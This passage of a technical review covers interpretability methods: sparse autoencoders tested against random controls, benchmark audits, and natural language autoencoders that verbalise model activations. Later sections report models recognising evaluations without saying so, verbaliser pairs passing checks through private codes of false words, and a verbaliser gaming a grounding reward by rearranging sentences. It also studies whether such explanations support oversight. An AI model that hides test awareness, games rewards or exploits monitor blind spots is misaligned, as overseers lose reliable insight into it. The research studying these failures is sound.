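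But better methods have not removed the variation, and some of it is probably real. GPT-2 small has backup heads, and the otherwise intact model still solved IOI when Chen and colleagues cut the three-edge path in one place. A model with several routes to an answer will contain several subgraphs that can produce it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests that the number of alternatives depends partly on the model and the input, perhaps because a small change can decide the answer when the model is unsure.

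How much uniqueness matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that any working explanation may satisfy someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to disable a behaviour, because another route could restore it, or who claims to have found the algorithm the model uses. One faithful circuit is not enough to support such a claim. Better evidence comes from edges that recur across repeated searches, still work on new kinds of input and remain necessary under several ablations, although even these edges may fit more than one account of what the components compute.

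## Sparse autoencoders and random controls, 2025 to 2026

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find better units of explanation than attention heads, MLPs and single neurons. SAEs are meant to undo superposition, on the assumption that each feature has its own direction and that a model uses only a few features at a time. If this is right, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, and finding those directions would reveal what the model represents.

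### Reconstruction with a sparsity penalty

An SAE's encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of latent activations $z_j$, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each one by a learned direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and adds the results to a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathop{\text{average}}_{\mathbf{x}} \Big[ \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| \Big].$$

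The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most latents inactive, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Many newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest latent activations for each input, BatchTopK keeps an average of $K$ per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

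The SAE objective rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so the learned directions may not be the model's own features, which researchers hoped to recover. Suppose "red" and "square" are two features whose directions have length one and are at right angles. An SAE with one latent for each needs activations of 1 and 1 to reconstruct a red square, giving a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent for "red square", pointing halfway between them, needs one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, giving a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so if red squares are common, training favours the combined latent, even if the model doesn't use that combination as a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats the recovery of features as a separate question from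 reconstruction.

An SAE may also become sparser without dividing the activations more finely. Zhang and Wang found that sparser SAEs concentrated more of their activity in a few dominant latents in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size for GPT-2 small. They leave open whether sparsity pressure splits features into smaller ones or mainly suppresses weaker latents.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by proxy scores, many of which are collected in a benchmark suite called SAEBench. Four are especially common:

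- *Explained variance* is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.
- *Automated interpretability* measures how well a language model can predict, from a written description of a latent, which texts activate it.
- *Sparse probing* picks the latents whose average activity differs most between, say, French text and other text, and trains a probe on those few latents alone.
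- *Causal editing*, on a benchmark called RAVEL, copies selected latents from "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French.

Language models produce a few enormous activations, and an SAE can explain most of the variance just by reproducing these. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for GPT-2 that left 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 14.9% when only content was measured.

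### SAEs for transformers with random weights

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the random control from saliency research to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To randomise a model, they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. One variant kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and another used Pythia's published weights from before training. They trained SAEs on each version and scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a latent's description.

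In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, and reconstruction was often similar. The gap in fuzzing scores was wider in the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred. Scores for this control were close to chance.

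The descriptions of the random models' latents were probably accurate. As with the randomised BERT, random weights do not remove all information about the text. If "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, the activations at that word will have something in common. An SAE can learn a latent for this shared pattern, and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict that latent's activity very well. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each latent's strongest activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later latents respond to more abstract things. In the randomised models, most latents stayed specific to one or a few tokens.

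For a single linear layer, it is easy to see how the structure survives. Suppose the input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{s} + \text{noise}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ lists which few word features are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{s} + W \cdot \text{noise}.$$

A random layer gives every feature a new direction, but the same few features remain present. Nonlinear layers may also add structure. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and pure Gaussian noise through a random two-layer MLP, and both became easier to reconstruct with few latents. They do not know whether preserved or added structure matters more in a transformer.

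Flaws in the test are a less likely explanation. Xupeng Chen later found cues in fuzzing items from EleutherAI's software, which Heap and colleagues also used. Such cues could raise the scores of trained and random models alike, but the noise control presumably had the same cues and still scored near chance.

A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in randomly initialized ones. The first version of their paper was called *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the later title shifts the criticism from the SAEs to the metrics. The result may depend on the data. Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs recovered far more about the board from trained chess models than from randomly initialized ones. Heap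 and colleagues suggest that language differs because its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers can directly measure whether an SAE recovers the true features if they create those features themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations by adding about 20 of them at a time with varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

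When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more frequent than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

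So few features can be enough largely because some features occur far more often than others. In this set-up, the most frequent 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarer half produce less than 1%. An SAE could miss that rarer half and lose almost nothing in explained variance, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare feature, such as one for deception.

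TopK's success is hard to carry over to real models because the method was given the number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when $K$ rose from 20 to 50. Korznikov and colleagues also think TopK's advantage may be an artefact of their simple data, because it disappeared on real activations.

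Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic model whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. With $K$ set to 20, the four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by similarity to the true features, from TopK (0.897 explained variance and 0.644 similarity) down to Matryoshka (0.773 and 0.309). Explained variance may therefore help to rank SAEs of equal sparsity on some data, even though a high value does not show that an SAE has found the features.

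### Partly frozen SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. Heap and colleagues had randomised the model and trained the whole SAE. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained model and holding part of the SAE at or near random values:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
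- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If the usual scores depended on learned features, these versions should do much worse than a fully trained SAE. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK in layer 12, with 160 active latents:

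| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines. The probing score is from the frozen decoder, which was far behind trained SAEs on editing, and the editing score is from the soft-frozen decoder, which was clearly behind them on probing with five latents.

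Their significance tests also show that training usually helps. Across 30 comparisons in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing with one latent in 21, and on causal editing in 20. With three seeds each, some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect. But the gains were much smaller than one would expect if a good score required learned directions. In sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

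### How random the baselines are

None of the three baselines is a random SAE. The soft-frozen decoder has the most freedom. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent that moves as far as allowed can have a cosine with a chosen feature about 30 times larger than expected by chance.

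Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can reach a given feature's direction within this limit is below $10^{-315}$. The latents therefore can't point exactly along the features, but they can still turn partly towards them, which may raise the scores. A stricter minimum cosine of 0.95, which leaves a component of at most 0.31 in a new direction, provides better evidence. Under that limit, probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

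In the frozen-decoder control, the decoder's directions stay fixed but the encoder is trained. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that random latents are interpretable. The fixed directions also contained some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution that matched the spread of its activations.

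The frozen encoder is the strictest baseline for interpretability because what each latent responds to is random. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, which is still surprising but a much weaker result than 0.87 against 0.90.

These objections limit what the baselines show about SAEs more than what they show about the scores. An SAE with fixed random directions hasn't learned the model's feature directions, so if it scores nearly the same as a trained SAE, the score isn't evidence that the trained SAE has learned them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reaches a similar result for sparse probing without training any SAE. It takes a dictionary from the matrix that Gemma uses to turn its final activations into logits, and this dictionary achieved 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy.

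### An audit of SAEBench

Even if a score doesn't prove that an SAE has found the true features, it might still distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested whether six of SAEBench's scores could do this.

Two of them, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) and *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), performed badly. SCR starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which profession and gender always go together. It then ablates the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how far the probe's accuracy on balanced data recovers. TPP ablates the $N$ latents that matter most to a probe for one profession. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for probes for other professions.

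Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents ablated, both SCR and TPP fell over training, as if the SAEs were getting worse. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of ten latents. One possible reason is that a better SAE needs fewer latents for each concept, so ablating 500 removes a lot of unrelated information, but this would not explain the fall at ten.

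On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, Chanin compared the scores of 35 SAEs with how closely their directions matched the true ones. TPP's rank correlation with this measure was −0.03 at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The other scores were better but often too noisy for the comparisons researchers make. Chanin trained four variants of one Matryoshka design from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that could be confidently distinguished from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine measures, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily have published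 a seed effect as an improvement. The measures broadly agreed on the ranking of SAEs with large differences in design, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants.

The most reliable score was *sae-probes*, a version of sparse probing. When Chanin repeated it on the same SAE with new seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.002 or less. Chanin attributes this consistency to using 113 datasets instead of the original's five and setting the strength of the probe's regularisation by cross-validation. More datasets average out the peculiarities of each one, and cross-validation makes the result depend less on how the researcher trained the probe. On the synthetic data, sparse probing also had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the true quality of the directions, for tasks that involved features the SAEs had room to learn.

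Accuracy on sae-probes and the interpretability score depend only on an SAE's encoder, so neither tests the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, giving each latent another latent's direction, these scores stayed at 0.881 and 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with entirely random weights and the same sparsity scored 0.291 on RAVEL and 0.745 on sae-probes, and the 0.745 could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result.

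RAVEL thus distinguished a fully random SAE from a trained one, although Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAE had matched a trained one on the same test. This is probably because the rest of a partly frozen SAE can learn to compensate for the frozen part. RAVEL also trains a mask that selects which latents to copy, so it can combine many imperfect latents into one successful edit. It seems to test whether an SAE's latents can jointly carry the right information, which they can do without there being a latent for each feature.

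### Matching latents to annotated concepts

Researchers who don't know the true features can instead compare latents with concepts that people have labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026). They used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

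The matching score is the average F1 over all labels, using the latents that best predict each label. A concept may be split between several latents, for instance if one responds to stripes and another to bellies, so the method can combine up to three. It starts with the latent that fits the label best, sets aside the images that latent covers, and looks for another that fits the rest. It stops when a new latent doesn't improve the F1 score.

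A latent that responds to branches could match "striped belly" if birds with striped bellies tend to sit on similar branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute or object. Their second metric, TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears.

Both measures were clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and TAPAScore dropped almost to zero. Three existing measures did not pass this test consistently. One barely changed, another failed on the bird photographs but not on the everyday scenes, and the third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

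This result is useful, but the control was easier to pass than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, because its SAE had no trained parts. RAVEL also passes a control like this. The matching score rises with the number of latents even in an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

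The two measures sometimes give conflicting results. For TopK on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents responded less reliably when the attribute changed. Both measures also depend on which concepts people chose to label, so an SAE would get no credit for finding features that the image model uses but nobody had annotated.

### Random controls in late 2026

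Papers still use automated interpretability as headline evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for the neurons of a new kind of transformer, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary one of the same width and 0.5 for guessing. The difference is good evidence that the new neurons are easier to describe. Scoring a version with random weights would help show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the design.

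Other studies have added controls suited to their claims. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested the names given to SAE latents on passages written to fit each name. Random directions did well on one measure because they were active on almost any text. When the study tested features on passages written for other features' names, neurons and random directions still scored 36% to 66%, while SAE latents scored 2% to 4%.

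*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to find matching items, for example in formal mathematics. Its rule, fixed in advance, was to drop the claim in its title if a random dictionary of the same size did about as well on at least half of the tests. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random dictionary was somewhat handicapped, because it had a single activation threshold for all its features while the SAE had one for each, and 11% of the random features were never active on a sample of the data. Still, learned latents can clearly beat random ones on some tasks.

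Another check is to train the same SAE from different seeds, which should produce the same features if SAEs find the model's own. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512, but for only 54.5% in one of 32,768. Latents that match in direction may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effect of ablating a latent carries over to its match in an SAE trained from another seed. Of 512 matched pairs, 54, 230 and 356 passed in three different settings. None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so the test is hard to pass by accident.

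The difference between trained SAEs and random controls seems clearest where researchers already know a good deal about what the model should represent, as with the chess board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a later experiment by Makelov and colleagues on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They used SAE latents to change specific variables in the circuit, such as which name the model gives, and an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

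## Explanations graded by rebuilding the activation, 2025 to 2026

With a sparse autoencoder, someone still has to work out what each latent means. *Activation verbalisation* skips that step by feeding the activation to a second language model, the verbaliser, which describes it in English or answers a question about it. The verbaliser is often a copy of the model under study, called the target model.

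Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. They insert an activation from the target model into the verbaliser while it completes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the verbaliser on activations paired with questions and known answers, and gives it the activations for every token of the text. Researchers tested these methods on simple facts. For example, the target model might process a text about the United States, and the verbaliser would have to name the country's currency.

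*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reports a baseline that answers the same questions without using any activations. An ordinary copy of the model is given the original text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline answered 64% of questions correctly, averaged over six kinds of fact. LIT also scored 64%, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

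LIT was still using the activations, because it never received the text and had no other way to identify the subject of the question. But it may have recovered only the text from them, then answered from its own knowledge. To check whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama given only these reconstructions again averaged 64%. Li and colleagues also designed a task in which the verbaliser had knowledge that the target model lacked, and the verbaliser often gave its own answers as if they came from the target.

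Questions with known answers also can't grade open-ended descriptions, which may mention anything. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that grades these descriptions by testing whether another model can rebuild the activation from them.

### Two models and a round trip

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) called this pair of models a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes four or five short passages. The other model, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the passages and outputs a vector that should match the original activation.

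Training minimises the squared distance between the activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Both vectors are scaled to length one, so

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(h, \hat{h}),$$

and the objective depends only on the angle between them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those that led to better reconstructions.

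The researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Without this warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. A penalty also kept the verbaliser close to its initial style. After the warm start, the two models usually explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

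Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned that "nothing in this objective constrains" the explanation to be readable or meaningfully related to the activation. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less cautious and had the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

As in simulation scoring, the grade comes from a model that sees only the description. But here that model trains together with the one that writes the description, so the two can adapt to each other in ways that a human reader does not share.

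### What the explanations helped to find

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where an explanation led to a discovery that other evidence confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the language of the response long before the model wrote in it, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a response left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data.

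The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by editing explanations. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation mentioned "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

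In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading: the added vector carries the content of the edit, and the model responds as it would to a prompt with the same content. The experiment would then show that the altered state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief.

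The same disagreement applies to *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation indicated a test. They flagged 4% of real coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but point out that it could instead represent an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format.

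Many specific claims in the explanations were false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text did not mention. Themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training.

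### Passing by gist

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited individual claims in the explanations from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. A language model altered one specific claim at a time and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. Dingeto called a claim *grounded* if altering it made the reconstruction worse by more than a set threshold. Grounding is separate from truth, because a reconstruction can depend on a false claim and be unaffected by changes to a true one.

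The explanations' reconstruction scores averaged 0.84, where 0 is the score for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at the loosest threshold of 0.02.

These figures are lower bounds. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit misses specific claims equally often, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%, which is still small. The edits also have to be precise. An editing model that Dingeto rejected often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims appear grounded.

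Larger changes to the explanations show where the score came from:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrased | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The reconstructor needs the content words as a group, but it still works when almost any single detail is wrong, so an explanation can score well by conveying the gist of the text. The activation may contain little more than the gist. Linear probes recovered specific facts from it about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist, so the verbaliser may have had no access to many of the details it supplied.

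### Passing by private code

False details can also matter to the reconstruction. To study this, Dingeto trained small transformers on stories made from a template, so the correct content of every explanation was known. Each story had a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The NLA received an activation taken before the activity and ending appeared.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass and would later juggle and find a bead. In the explanation, she was at the market with a mirror and would later paint and find a shell. The explanation still scored 0.94. Changing "Mia", the one correct detail, lowered the score by only 0.01, while changing the false details "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The model had not yet reached the activity in the story, so "paint" could not have been a report of it.

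Dingeto calls such wording a *private code*. The verbaliser and reconstructor had learned to use certain false words as signals, much as L2X's selector used a pixel's position to encode a digit. These codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

The remedy also resembles the one for L2X. Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. In the story slots that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 with the original reconstructor to 0.08–0.23 with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to the independent reconstructor being less accurate overall.

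These tiny models had a vocabulary of a few dozen possible answers, which makes a code easy to establish. For the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code that relies on odd phrasing. But a faithful paraphrase would still place Mia at the market, so this test could miss a code made of false claims.

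### Identification without discrimination

Someone who uses an NLA to oversee a model needs to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls this ability *discrimination* and distinguishes it from *identification*, the ability to tell which activation an explanation describes.

The experiments used one released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and real chatbot conversations. Denamganaï used the NLA's reconstructor to turn each candidate account into a vector, then ranked the accounts by how close their vectors were to the real activation. Denamganaï regards this as a generous test because a human overseer would have neither the activation nor any conventions the NLA's two models had developed.

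The identification test compared each of 40 explanations with eight explanations of activations from other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons. In the discrimination test, another model changed one claim in the explanation, in one case only by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7% over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

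This result may reflect a weak preference for the truth, because the original explanation beat versions with random word swaps only about half the time. Denamganaï had expected the fluent false accounts to be harder to reject than these swaps, but they were slightly easier.

However, the experiment assumes that the original explanation was true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text contradicted or did not support 92.6% of the claims by Anthropic's released NLA for this model. Some of these claims may still be true, since a text can't show what the model expected to come next. But many of Denamganaï's comparisons may have been between two false explanations, and even a perfect judge would have had no reason to prefer either. The 60.2% is therefore weak evidence about how well the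 reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. It does show that the reconstructor barely responds to which of two specific claims an explanation makes.

Denamganaï also checked whether the reconstructor had trouble with the edited accounts because an outside model wrote them. If the reconstructor relied on a private code in the choice of words, a faithful rewrite by that model should have moved the reconstruction far. The median rewrite moved it only 2.1% as far as replacing the explanation with one from another conversation. This checkpoint therefore showed no such code, although 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that distance.

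Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which reconstructors for one model used explanations written for another. Reconstruction still worked, but it got worse by an amount equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This is closer to Dingeto's test with an independent partner, but the loss could come from a code or from differences between the models' activations.

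### Why reconstruction rewards so little detail

The objective compares a reconstruction with one activation and does not test whether the explanation rules out a false account of it. The verbaliser's training does compare several explanations of the same activation, so a true claim could be rewarded if it improved the reconstruction, but the improvement may be too small for this to happen reliably.

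In Denamganaï's experiments, the reconstruction was about 22° from the activation, and changing one word moved it by about 1.6°. Most of that movement was at right angles to the existing error, as one would expect in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving 1.6° at right angles gives a new error of

$$\arccos(\cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ) \approx 22.06^\circ.$$

The squared distance rises about half a percent, from 0.1456 to 0.1464. This matches the average increase of 0.06° that Denamganaï measured for accounts with one false claim. An account from another conversation increased the error by 23.86°. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78°, far more than adding a false claim did.

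Some information earns no reward even with a perfect reconstructor. Lek and colleagues proved that if $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that would lead to explanation $z$, the lowest possible expected loss is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|.$$

The explanation affects this loss only through that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Always guessing "right" gives squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 in the four cases, which average 2. An explanation that the direction is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but guessing "right" now gives an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2, and no other direction does better. The explanation is true and informative, but it doesn't lower the loss.

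A direct test of whether the objective favours truth is to start an NLA on false explanations. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, did this by using implausible summaries in one NLA's warm start. According to Denamganaï's account, after training this NLA explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normal NLA. A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one, whose figure had been 21% before reinforcement learning lowered it. The judge may have been harsh, but the two NLAs had nearly the same reconstruction score despite a tenfold difference in plausibility.

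Such explanations can still be useful. Lek and colleagues found that more than 75% of claims in four released NLAs were unsupported or contradicted. But another language model that saw only the explanations could classify properties of the text with 79% to 86% accuracy, and pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. False details can still identify the topic, as a false quotation about the right dynasty does.

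When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model, the training or the counting method. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

### Changing what the verbaliser is rewarded for

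Dingeto trained the Qwen verbaliser with two methods that rewarded grounding directly. Both raised the training score, but the separate audit found no increase in grounded claims. The verbaliser had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units that the score counted.

In Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA, the reconstructor instead receives the explanation with a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, noise might leave a right-pointing activation halfway between right and up. The explanation "horizontal" now helps because it rules out up. The verbaliser's reward adds up the errors over many noise levels, so it can reward information that the average doesn't capture.

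| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA (%) | Same, Flow-NLA (%) | Classification accuracy, standard NLA (%) | Same, Flow-NLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA's explanations contained fewer unsupported claims and were almost as useful, though they were slightly worse for predicting how two of the three models would respond to a prompt. Most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward still measures how well the text predicts an activation, so a false phrase that improves the prediction can be rewarded.

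Denamganaï proposes adding the missing comparison to training by rewarding a pair when a true account scores above a closely matched false one. Such matched accounts could also serve as a test. Both uses require knowing which account is true, which is feasible for claims about a conversation but much harder for claims about what a model intends.

### Training the target model to stay readable

Dingeto's preferred repair changes the model under study. One way would be to train its activations to resemble their own reconstructions. This would raise the score, but in Dingeto's experiments it made the activations easier to describe by removing information that probes could previously read.

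RECAP, Dingeto's alternative, adds small linear predictors during the target model's training. They must read chosen facts from an activation, and the correct answers come from the text. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}},$$

where $w$ sets how much readability counts. New NLAs trained on the resulting story models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in any of five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

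The results were weaker on the pretrained model Pythia-160M. Dingeto chose 64 words whose recent presence in the text should stay readable. Newly trained probes detected them with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. A new verbaliser was clearly less reliable than the probes. Only 44% of the words it reported had recently appeared in the text, up from 6% without RECAP.

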